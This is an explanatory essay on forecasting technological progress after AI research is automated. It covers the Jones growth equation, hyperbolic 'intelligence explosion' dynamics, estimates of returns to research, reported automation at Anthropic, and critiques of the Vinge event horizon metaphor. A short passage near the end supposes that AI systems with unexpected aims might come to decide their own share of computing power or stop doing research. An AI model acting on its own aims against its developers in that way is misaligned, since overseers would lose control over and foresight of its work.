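# Forecasting technological progress after the automation of research: do growth models still hold?

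## What is forecast, and what a growth model of research says

A forecast of progress after the automation of research is an estimate of how fast a technology would advance once machines did the research that people do now. Economists and AI forecasters have mostly studied artificial intelligence itself, because AI research improves a technology that can also do the research. If AI systems did all AI research from next year on, could anyone predict how fast AI would improve after that, and on what basis?

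*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, mentions economic models that predict many years of progress, at the current rate, in a matter of months. Some writers think nobody can forecast anything that happens after research is automated.

Estimates of this kind usually come from a growth model, which is a set of equations linking the rate of technological progress to research inputs, such as people and computing power, and to the current level of technology. Automation here means AI systems doing research tasks that people did before, and full automation means that no research task needs a person. The process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more, is usually called recursive self-improvement. The dispute is over whether this loop speeds up progress or peters out.

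### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that automating research would speed up technological progress. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually dated to 1965 by later writers) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

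The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably". A better designer also faces harder problems, because research tends to use up the easy improvements first. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 percent better, the successor manages a 5 percent improvement, the next one 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine in the series designs a better machine, as Good required, but the series levels off about 21 percent above where it began. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make the same objection to Good by name, arguing that full automation does not guarantee an explosion, since returns may diminish or some scarce input may hold the loop back. Whether an explosion follows depends on how fast the problems get harder compared with how fast the designers get better.

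### The Jones equation

Several recent models of AI research start from an equation that Jones (1995) developed for whole economies in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Growth theory in the early 1990s implied a "scale effect," meaning that an economy with more researchers should grow at a faster rate. Jones objected that industrialized countries had been adding researchers for decades without a matching rise in their growth rates.

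His repair makes the number of new ideas per year depend on how many people are looking for ideas and on how many ideas they already have. In symbols:

new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of ideas so far, and δ (delta) is a constant that reflects how productive a single researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort, such as two teams pursuing the same idea at the same time. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers produce only about 1.4 times as many new ideas.

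The other parameter, β (beta), measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is zero and the number of researchers stays the same, new ideas per year rise in direct proportion to the stock, so the stock grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If β is above zero, that percentage falls as the stock grows. With β at 0.5, a stock four times as large yields only twice as many new ideas per year, so the growth rate halves.

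For AI, forecasters often take A to be algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to reach a given capability. A doubles when the computing power needed halves. Cunningham and colleagues give a rough estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model matching GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They compare models by how well they predict text, which is a narrow measure of capability. That is about nine and a half doublings of A in seven years, or one every nine months if the pace was steady.

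Economists call exponents like λ and 1−β elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. With λ at 0.5, one percent more researchers produce about half a percent more ideas. If the number of researchers never changes, growth depends on 1−β, the elasticity of new ideas with respect to the existing stock. Growth speeds up if 1−β is above 1, is exponential if it is exactly 1, and slows if it is below 1.

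Cunningham and colleagues cite Bloom and co-authors (2020), who found this elasticity to be well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Steady progress in those industries required ever more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues add that studies of software and AI algorithms also put the elasticity below 1, if one excludes any help AI gives to research.

The growth rate of A is the yearly flow of ideas divided by the stock, or δ × L^λ ÷ A^β. For that rate to hold steady, L^λ must grow as fast as A^β, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as L. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. If r is 2, each doubling of research effort brings two doublings of efficiency in the long run.

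The same ratio explains Jones's result that long-run growth depends on population growth. If the population and the number of researchers both grow by 1 percent a year, ideas eventually grow by r percent a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, the growth rate of ideas falls toward zero, no matter how clever the researchers are.

### Extending a trend, or modelling what produces it

Many AI forecasts extend a trend line instead of using a growth model. METR's best-known series tracks the length of the tasks that AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 109 days on its previous set of tasks. Over two years, task length would grow about 100-fold at the older rate and nearly 300-fold at the newer one. Part of the revision came from rescoring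 the same models, which lowered the scores of older ones such as GPT-4 and raised those of recent ones such as GPT-5.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress, takes a more careful approach. It fits several candidate curves to four measures of capability, then checks how well each curve predicts data not used to fit it. This is a good test of which curve describes the past. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, the kind that work through a problem at length before answering.

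But no curve of this sort has a term for who did the work. The points on METR's chart come from years in which AI companies hired more people, bought more chips and, lately, gave more of the work to AI systems, and the fitted line does not separate the effects of these changes. The formula would still give 89 days if the laboratories had no human researchers.

A growth model does have such a term, the L in Jones's equation, and a forecaster can change what goes into it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes how recent models do this. Once AI can do research as well as a person, research labor equals the computing power available for research multiplied by the efficiency of the AI. Doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. A therefore enters the equation twice, as the stock of ideas and as part of L, and its exponent rises from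 1−β to 1+λ−β.

Invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3. With a fixed human staff, the exponent on A is 0.7 and growth keeps slowing. With AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips, the exponent is 1.3 and growth keeps speeding up (in the equation, it reaches infinity at a finite date). If β is 0.9 instead, growth slows much faster with the human staff, and it also slows with the AI researchers because their exponent is now 0.7. With computing power fixed, AI researchers speed up growth only if λ exceeds β, which is the same as r exceeding 1, and the slope of a trend line can't show whether it does.

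Trend lines need few assumptions, and if partial automation speeds up progress, they will show it as a bend. A forecaster who trusts a badly estimated r could easily do worse than one who just extends the line. But the bend appears only after the change that caused it, and a forecast of the period after full automation has to be made before there is any bend to measure.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

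By the AI companies' own accounts, automation of their research was extensive but still partial by late 2026. In September Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. The figure uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, no human in the loop, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. "Leads" is AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large portions of a task under close human direction, and Anthropic reported no AL5 work in any area it measured. It built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. OpenAI published an update on its own efforts to automate research the same month, according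 to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. It has also said that it is "making strong progress" toward an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The skeptical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a November 30 passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no AI could yet build the system that would replace it, though one might be able to before long.

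One outside check comes from METR, which spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that much of the speed-up came from AI, but they also understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. It is hard for outsiders to judge how strong the evidence for these findings is. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

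Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that only evidence from inside the companies can. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, says that such evidence is patchy and depends almost entirely on voluntary disclosure, and that the existing evidence is insufficient for forecasting where automated AI research will go.

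Even the unredacted numbers are hard to use in a growth model. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model told METR, in informal polls and interviews, that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The models were improving about twice as fast. The comparison is rough, because the two figures cover different periods and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Still, a forecaster who wants a value for L has to decide whether Anthropic's research labor has doubled, grown twelvefold, or changed by some other amount.

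### Where a model can go wrong

The most obvious danger is that the estimates of λ and β are wrong. They come from research that people did, and when the two values are close, a small error in either can turn a forecast of acceleration into a forecast of slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the elasticities may also change, so even a correctly measured acceleration can end later.

A forecaster could also have good numbers and the wrong equation. Jones's formula raises A to a power, which is convenient, but nothing about research requires it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives an alternative in which each AI researcher's contribution grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another. Growth in that model is also faster than exponential, but it never reaches infinity at a finite date. The two equations could be very hard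 to tell apart over a short stretch of data.

The model may also track the wrong quantity. If A is efficiency, a runaway in A means a great many more artificial researchers of the same ability on the same chips. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this a labor explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Cunningham and colleagues have the opposite worry, that AI systems might improve rapidly at the narrow task of optimizing AI research benchmarks but hardly at all at the broader tasks that the rest of the economy would pay for. In that case, even an exactly correct forecast of A could be of very little use in predicting how fast anything outside the laboratory would change.

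## The comparison with a black hole's event horizon

A forecaster can in principle correct a wrong elasticity or equation. Some writers make a more sweeping objection, that no model people can build will be useful once machines more intelligent than people do the research. They often compare the period after automation to the inside of a black hole, which nobody outside the event horizon can see.

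The comparison with an event horizon is so familiar that readers can mistake it for an argument. It has changed considerably since the 1980s, and most versions have little to do with whether anyone could forecast a rate of progress.

### Where the image came from

Histories of the idea usually begin with *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), which does not mention black holes. Ulam wrote it for the American Mathematical Society about his late friend and fellow mathematician. He recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. He did not make clear which of them chose the word "singularity". Ulam (1957) had told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he wrote the first draft in haste, so the phrase may not be an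 exact record of anything von Neumann said.

To a mathematician, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving well, for instance by becoming infinite. The function e^(1/x) has an especially bad kind, called an essential singularity, at zero. It grows without limit as x approaches zero from above and falls toward zero as x approaches from below, so no single value fits at that point. Ulam may have meant only a dramatic break. In his sentence he wrote about human life changing beyond recognition, not about whether anyone could forecast what came next. He did describe von Neumann as a forecaster who extended his detailed knowledge of history into the future by "a sort of analytic continuation," the mathematician's term for carrying a function beyond the region where it was first defined. Most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were right,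 according to Ulam, but he wrongly expected another calamity almost immediately afterwards.

The black hole comparison came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge lists a January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity," and Danaylov (2012), in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, reproduces the page. Vinge likened the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the center of a black hole because human understanding could not penetrate either. He then built novels around the idea. Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, retells their central mystery, in which a few people return from temporary isolation to find that civilization has vanished. They work out that innovations that used to take years had begun to take months and then days before the record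 stops.

Vinge (1993) gave the idea its best-known statement in an essay for a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He defined the Singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules." His images for it were an opaque wall that science fiction writers felt across the future and the shock wave in a fast-moving gas. The essay doesn't mention a black hole or a horizon. The entry on the "event horizon thesis" at LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, quotes his definition without the word "old." The essay circulated in more than one version, so the omission may not have started there. It matters because someone who discards old models can still look for new ones.

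Vinge also made forecasts in the same essay, though it is the text people cite most often for the unknowability of the future. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected progress to be much faster afterwards, and thought the change itself would probably be quicker than any earlier technical revolution. He fell back on analogies, such as the rise of humankind, only when he asked what the world would be like a month or two later.

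By 1998 people arguing about the essay were already using "horizon" for a limit on prediction. Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, made the connection with black holes explicit the following year, though he may not have been the first to do so. He wrote that people treated events decades away, beyond "the imagined event horizon," as unknowable. He quoted Stephen Hawking on the failure of prediction at the singularity, which is at the center of a black hole, but placed the limit of human foresight at the horizon, which is further out.

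The name stuck after the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools: Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. An Alignment Forum entry associates these respectively with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Vinge and Good. In its strong form, Accelerating Change holds that technology follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so people can predict it. The Event Horizon school holds that prediction stops at superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond any human one. People who speak of "the singularity" as a single idea often combine parts of these two conflicting views.

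### What the physics would have to match

An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole. Nothing inside it, including light, can get out, so no one outside can ever see what happens there. But the known laws of physics still hold at the horizon. A person falling into the black hole at the center of the Milky Way, which has the mass of about four million Suns, would feel nothing special when crossing it. Einstein's general relativity describes the crossing and the rest of the fall, which would last at most about a minute. The theory fails at the end, at the central singularity, where it gives an infinite density.

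It took physicists a long time to get this straight. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published the first exact solution of Einstein's equations, for the space around a spherical mass. One term in it is

1 ÷ (1 − R/r)

where r is roughly the distance from the center and R is the radius of the horizon, about three kilometers for an object with the mass of the Sun. When r equals R, the term divides by zero. For decades many physicists took this for a real breakdown at the horizon, but the infinity came from the coordinates Schwarzschild had used.

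Longitude does the same thing at the North Pole. An aircraft flying along the equator at 900 kilometers an hour crosses about 8 degrees of longitude an hour. If it passes one kilometer from the pole at the same speed, it briefly crosses more than 50,000 degrees an hour. Over the pole itself the rate is infinite, though nothing happens to the aircraft. To check whether an infinity is real or only a result of the coordinates, physicists calculate something that does not depend on the coordinates, such as the curvature of space-time. One standard measure of curvature is 12R² ÷ r⁶, where r is the radial coordinate and R is its value at the horizon. This measure is finite at the horizon, where it equals 12 ÷ R⁴, but infinite at the center in any coordinates.

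Vinge's 1983 comparison was with the center of a black hole, so it requires a theory that breaks down. Research automation has a rough equivalent, because some growth models predict an infinite level of technology at a finite date. Physicists usually take such an infinity as a sign that the theory is missing something. In *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, the astrophysicist Hut (2017) gives the example of early models of the atom, in which electrons circled the nucleus like planets. Calculations showed that these electrons would lose energy and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second, with the attraction becoming infinite as the distance shrank to zero. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong, and over the next few decades they built quantum theory. Hut thinks people who predict a technological singularity make the mistake those physicists avoided, which is to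 treat a model's infinity as real.

On this reading, an infinite forecast is a sign that the equation has left out something, such as a limited supply of chips, that would take over before the infinity arrived. That is a reason to distrust the equation near the predicted date, but it doesn't show that no better equation exists. Vinge's novels contain the stronger claim that the new models are beyond human intelligence, but nothing in the physics of a singularity supports it. Physicists don't yet have a theory of the center of a black hole, but they are still looking for one.

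The comparison with an event horizon requires a barrier to information, and research automation creates none. Nobody can get information from the future, but that is true whether or not research is automated. Once it is automated, forecasters can still measure progress and correct their models. The closest thing to a horizon in AI research so far is secrecy, such as Anthropic's redaction of METR's evidence, which the company can reverse.

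Astronomers can work out a black hole's mass, electric charge and spin from how other objects move around it, and can calculate how much its event horizon will grow if a given mass falls in, even though they know nothing about what is happening inside. A forecaster who wants to know how fast technology will advance, but does not need to know what it will consist of, is in a broadly similar position.

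Philosophical critics object to the word "singularity" on each of three readings. The literal reading is a quantity that becomes infinite, which they consider a mathematical artifact that probably never occurs in nature. A looser reading is that acceleration continues, but they argue that this goes beyond the evidence, because the data that fit an accelerating curve also fit an S-shaped one that later levels off. If neither reading is right, they say, the word is nonsense and researchers should stop using it.

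The objection about S-shaped curves is serious for anyone who extends trend lines. On the standard S-curve, a technology at 1 percent of its ceiling still grows at 99 percent of its initial rate, and at 10 percent of the ceiling it grows at 90 percent. With ordinary measurement error, a forecaster could easily miss the difference. But the S-curve these critics recommend is itself a forecast, so their objection doesn't show that the future is unpredictable. A forecaster can also drop the word without losing anything, since Jones's equation doesn't depend on it.

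### The argument from intelligence

The LessWrong entry briefly states an argument for unpredictability that does not depend on the black hole comparison. The first three steps below are from the entry, and someone would have to add the last two to rule out forecasts of progress.

1. Anyone who could always predict what a superintelligence would do would be a superintelligence.
2. No person is a superintelligence.
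3. So no person can always predict what a superintelligence will do.
4. What happens after the automation of research depends on what superintelligences do.
5. So no person can predict what happens after the automation of research.

The first step is nearly right. Someone who could predict every line of a proof that a superintelligence was about to write could write the proof themselves. But a person with a copy of the program and enough paper could in principle work through its calculations by hand and get the same output, only much later. If one word takes a trillion operations and the person does one a second, the first word would take about 32,000 years. The step should therefore specify that the prediction has to arrive before the event.

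The second step is true by definition, but it may not apply to the period being forecast. AI systems could do all AI research without being superintelligent, if there were enough of them and they were about as good as human researchers. Vinge distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-level mind running very fast, from the "strong" kind, a different sort of mind. He doubted that a dog's mind would arrive at any human insight even if it ran for a thousand dog years. The argument from intelligence concerns the strong kind. A forecast for the first year or two after full automation might involve only the weak kind, and people have some experience of predicting what large numbers of human-level researchers achieve.

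The conclusion fails in any case, because the word "always" appears in the third step but not in the fifth. Nobody can predict everything a superintelligence will do, but we may still be able to predict something about the results.

Chess is the usual illustration. A beginner can't predict a master's moves, because he would have to play as well as the master to do so, but he can predict that he will lose. The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, quantifies this kind of prediction. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent of the available points, and one rated 800 points above should score about 99 percent. The formula requires no knowledge of chess, only the results of earlier games.

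The LessWrong entry gives the same reply in general terms. If people can predict a superintelligence's goals, they can predict that it will probably achieve them, even if they have no idea how. Much of the difficulty is then in predicting the goals. The rules of chess fix the goal and allow only three results, whereas an AI system might be pursuing something its makers did not intend.

Critics who answered Vinge in the late 1990s added that a prediction can be useful without being certain. Nobody knew for sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in 1996, but he was much more likely to win than lose. They also pointed out that unpredictability is a strong claim, because anyone who believed it would have no reason to prepare for superintelligence, since no preparation would look more likely to help than any other. Vinge, however, hoped that people might nudge events in a less harmful direction.

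The details of the future have been unpredictable before. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction records the view that earlier generations could not have predicted today's world of phones and constant data, so some version of the Singularity has already happened. That seems to stretch the term too far to be useful, but it does show that forecasters can miss the details and still get some of the totals about right.

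### From winning to a rate

The chess reply is less helpful to someone who wants a rate. A spectator who is sure the master will win still doesn't know whether it will take 20 moves or 60. That depends on how well the loser defends, and the spectator would want records of similar games to estimate it.

In research, the problems take the place of the opponent. A very capable AI system that aims to build better AI will probably find improvements if there are any to find, so the direction of progress is fairly easy to predict. The pace depends on how many improvements remain and how quickly they get harder. Jones's equation represents the second of these as β, which intelligence alone does not determine. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky similarly identifies the key issue in Good's intelligence explosion as "returns on cognitive reinvestment," roughly how much more intelligence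 an AI gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself. This is closely related to r, the returns to research, and people can at least try to estimate it.

But the Elo formula can't predict results for a newcomer who has never played a rated game, because he has no rating. Fully automated research is in a similar position, since nobody can measure its λ and β yet. Unlike a horizon, which no amount of measurement could overcome, this is an ordinary gap in the evidence that a few months of measurement could begin to fill once such research exists.

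The argument most plausibly shows that particular inventions can't be predicted, since predicting one in full detail is more or less the same as making it. That was also true when people did all the research, yet they could sometimes predict the rate of progress. In 1975 Gordon Moore, a founder of the chipmaker Intel, projected that the number of components on a chip would soon be doubling about every two years, though he couldn't have listed the techniques that kept this going for the next three decades.

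Defenders of the horizon still have a good reply, which is that predicting the rate of progress may require predicting the inventions. Whether it does depends on how progress is divided among them. Suppose progress consists of 1,000 independent improvements of similar size, and the forecaster's typical error about each is as large as the improvement itself. The errors largely cancel, and the typical error for the total is only about 3 percent (one divided by the square root of 1,000). If a single improvement is instead expected to account for half of all progress, with the same relative uncertainty, the typical error for the total is about 50 percent. So if a superintelligence advances mainly by rare, enormous discoveries, its rate of progress will be almost as hard to predict as the discoveries. This seems to me the most defensible form of the horizon claim about rates, but it is a claim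 about how discoveries vary in size and would apply equally to human science.

Forecasters may also be unable to learn the AI systems' aims, which affect the rate of progress too. Growth models take the share of computing power that goes to research as given. As long as companies decide that share, outsiders can estimate it from budgets and purchases. If AI systems came to decide it themselves, forecasters would need to know the systems' aims, and a system with unexpected aims might stop doing AI research altogether.

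Physical limits apply to all systems, regardless of their goals or intelligence. Sandberg gives two in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Nothing travels faster than light, so the resources of a civilization spreading through space can grow no faster than the cube of the time elapsed, and growth that depends on those resources must eventually slow to that pace. Physics also limits how much information an object can hold, to around 10^43 bits for one that is a meter across and has a mass of one kilogram. People can discover more such limits without new physics. In 1982, physicists used only principles known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state.

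These limits are firm but too distant to help much with forecasting the next decade. A 30-terabyte hard drive weighs less than a kilogram and holds about 2.4 × 10^14 bits, so storage could double about 95 times before it reached Sandberg's cap. Scarce inputs are more useful to a forecaster. A superintelligence would still need chips, electricity and the results of experiments, and forecasters can already count chip factories and power stations. It might find ways to use less of these inputs, so the counts are only a starting point for estimating the rate of progress.

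### A span that shrinks in years

A weaker claim than the horizon thesis survives most of these objections. Perhaps forecasters can always foresee about the same amount of progress, but that amount takes less time when progress is faster. Similarly, a driver whose headlights reach 100 meters sees about seven seconds ahead at 50 kilometers an hour and half that at 100.

Vinge offered his own career as evidence that the span was shrinking. When he began writing in the early 1960s, he told Salon (1999), it was easy to have ideas that did not come true for 20 or 30 years. In the 1993 essay he put the lead time of a new idea at about eighteen months, though he admitted he might just be losing his imagination with age.

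Vinge's numbers fit the weaker claim badly. A fall from 20 or 30 years to eighteen months is a factor of 13 to 20. Computer hardware did not speed up by nearly that much over the period, and Vinge himself described its progress as an amazingly steady curve. If hardware doubled every two years throughout, his foresight shrank from at least ten doublings to less than one. Either the amount of progress he could foresee also shrank, or the lead time of a novelist's ideas is a poor measure of foresight. The second seems more likely, since the lead time is one man's impression and depends on which ideas he happened to have.

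For AI, the weaker claim can be stated in doublings of algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a forecaster can predict what AI systems will be able to do up to four doublings from now. That is three years ahead at one doubling every nine months, which is close to the recent average, but only four months ahead at one doubling a month. If the pace changed, the forecaster would be wrong only about when AI systems would gain those abilities.

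This works only if measurement keeps up with progress. During METR's roughly eleven weeks at Anthropic, efficiency would have grown by less than a third of a doubling at the slower pace, so the findings would still have been fairly current. At the faster pace, efficiency would have doubled two and a half times before METR finished. Unless AI systems also sped up measurement, forecasters would be working from more outdated information, and their forecasts would cover less progress as well as fewer years.

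Much of the rest of the world would still move at its usual pace. A chip factory, for example, might take three years to build. If efficiency doubles every nine months, a forecaster who can see four doublings ahead can predict efficiency up to the day the factory opens. If it doubles every month, the same forecaster can see only four months ahead, and efficiency will double 36 times before the factory opens.

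## How a growth model reaches infinity, and how its errors grow on the way

The pace of one doubling a month might not hold either. When AI systems do the research, each doubling of efficiency adds researchers, so the next doubling may take less time than the last. These growth models reach infinity only in the sense that, if the times shrink fast enough, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite number of months.

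*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses a toy example to show how a growth model can reach infinity in a finite time. One AI system runs on a fixed stock of chips and writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two systems. Suppose each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling needs three papers, which two systems write in a month and a half. The third needs four and a half, which four systems write in a little over a month. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings take eight months in total.

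If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the one before, the first three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress never stops, but it keeps slowing down. If each doubling takes twice as many papers as the one before, progress neither speeds up nor slows down, because twice as many systems have twice as much work to do.

### From the Jones equation to a date

The Jones equation turns this pattern into a date for any λ and β. With L replaced by computing power, C, times A, it becomes

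new ideas per year = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With computing power fixed, δ × C^λ is a constant, k. We write e for λ − β (not the mathematical constant 2.718...). Then A rises each year by k × A^(1+e), and its growth rate is that amount divided by A, or k × A^e.

As A rises, the growth rate falls if e is below zero, stays at k if e is zero, and rises if e is above zero (that is, if r is above 1). *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, so its values of r differ from those here, although the threshold is also 1.

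To find when A becomes infinite, we can work out how long each small gain in A takes and add up the times. A gain of size dA takes dA ÷ (k × A^(1+e)) years. The total time from the starting level, A(0), to some higher level A is

[A(0)^(−e) − A^(−e)] ÷ (e × k)

When e is above zero, A^(−e) shrinks toward zero as A grows, so even an infinite A takes only a finite time. Call that time t*. The starting growth rate, g, is k × A(0)^e, so the formula simplifies to

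t* = 1 ÷ (e × g)

and the level at any earlier time t is

A(t) = A(0) × (1 − t/t*)^(−1/e)

Economists call this hyperbolic growth. Each doubling takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before. In the toy example that factor was 0.75, which makes e about 0.42.

### Two forecasters who almost agree

Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, so that e is 0.2. One forecaster measures a starting growth rate of 1.00 a year, which would double efficiency about every eight months if it stayed constant. Another measures 1.11 (10/9) but agrees on everything else. The first forecaster calculates that t* is 5.0 years away, and the second calculates 4.5 years.

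| Years after full automation | A as a multiple of its start, rate 1.00 | A as a multiple of its start, rate 1.11 | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 19 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3,100 | 59,000 | 19 |
| 4.4 | 40,000 | 180 million | 4,600 |
| 4.5 | 100,000 | infinite | none |

The two forecasts are still tolerably close after two years, but very far apart after 4.4 years. Under exponential growth, with the same difference in the starting rate, one forecast would be only 1.6 times the other by then.

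The feedback that speeds up progress also enlarges forecast errors, because a slightly higher starting rate raises A, which raises the growth rate again. If the first forecaster's rate is too low by 1 percent, the forecast of A is too low by about 3 percent after two years. After 4.4 years, the true value is 46 percent above the forecast.

But the two forecasters nearly agree on when A will reach a given level. One expects it to reach a million times its starting level after 4.7 years and the other after 4.2, a gap of less than six months. The gap is about the same for a billion times. This is because the starting rate enters the formula only through t/t*, which equals e × g × t, so a rate 11 percent higher makes the wait for every level 10 percent shorter, however high the level is.

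So a forecaster near t* can still usefully predict when efficiency will have risen a millionfold, but not how far it will have risen by next June. Someone who judged these two forecasters only on the level after 4.4 years would conclude that at least one of them understood nothing, even though their growth rates differed by only about a tenth.

### What a small change in β does

The dates are this well behaved only if the forecaster knows e. Keep λ at 0.8 and the starting rate at 1.00, and change β:

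| β | r | t* | A after 6 months | A after 2 years | Years to a millionfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.33 | 5 years | 1.69 | 13 | 4.7 |
| 0.75 | 1.07 | 20 years | 1.66 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 0.85 | 0.94 | none | 1.64 | 6.7 | 20 |

Raising β by a quarter, from 0.6 to 0.75, makes t* four times as distant, and raising it slightly further eliminates t*. The millionfold date, which barely moved when the starting rate changed, goes from 4.7 years to 20. Both dates are sensitive to β because e is a small difference between two larger numbers, so this increase in β reduces e by three quarters.

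Data from the first six months of fully automated research would do little to show whether progress was heading for a runaway or a slowdown. The three forecasts are still within 4 percent of one another at that point, and nobody measures algorithmic efficiency that precisely.

The last row also shows that progress can be very fast even while its growth rate is falling. With β at 0.85, the growth rate takes 20 years to halve, and by then A has risen a millionfold. Eth and Davidson make a similar point about the first year. Suppose efficiency initially doubles in a month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and AI software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the infinite series of doublings takes less than three months in total. The value of r matters enormously in the long run, but the initial speed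 of progress can matter as much in the first few months.

Nobody knows that starting speed to within 11 percent either. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a simulation study from the research organization Forethought, which also published Eth and Davidson's report, assumes that full automation would speed up software progress to between 2 and 32 times its 2020–2024 pace. Since t* is inversely proportional to the starting speed, that range alone makes the latest t* 16 times as distant as the earliest.

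### How well anyone knows r

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) is the most careful attempt to measure r for software. It compares four methods. The simplest divides the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of research effort, which gives r if both rates are constant. The other methods fit the Jones equation, or an approximation to it, to data over time and allow for random noise.

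Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted its gains in Elo rating into gains in efficiency, with about 99 points counting as a doubling, and measured research effort by the number of tests that its developers' shared testing platform completed each day. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and tests by 23 percent, so the simple method gives an r of 2.4, which implies a runaway. When they fitted the whole equation, allowing for sudden jumps such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a neural network, r came out at 0.825, which implies a slowdown. The second method is better because growth in chess software was not steady, but its standard error is 0.15, so a true value of 1 or slightly more would not be surprising.

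For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over the whole period. They measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers in each field, and estimated r with Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it with data. Their starting range for r was deliberately wide, with 90 percent of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5.

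| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a method for optimizing plans) | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All four medians are above 1, which is some evidence for a runaway. But only the interval for SAT solvers excludes 1, and the doubling time for SAT solvers has the weakest support of any number in the table. It is based on the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and a remark in another paper that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues warn that, with so little data, nobody can test whether the equation fits a field, and that the intervals understate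 the uncertainty.

These intervals are wide compared with the changes in β above. The three values of β correspond to values of r from 0.94 to 1.33, and that range was enough to change the result from a runaway within five years to no runaway. The interval for computer vision is about four times as wide as that range.

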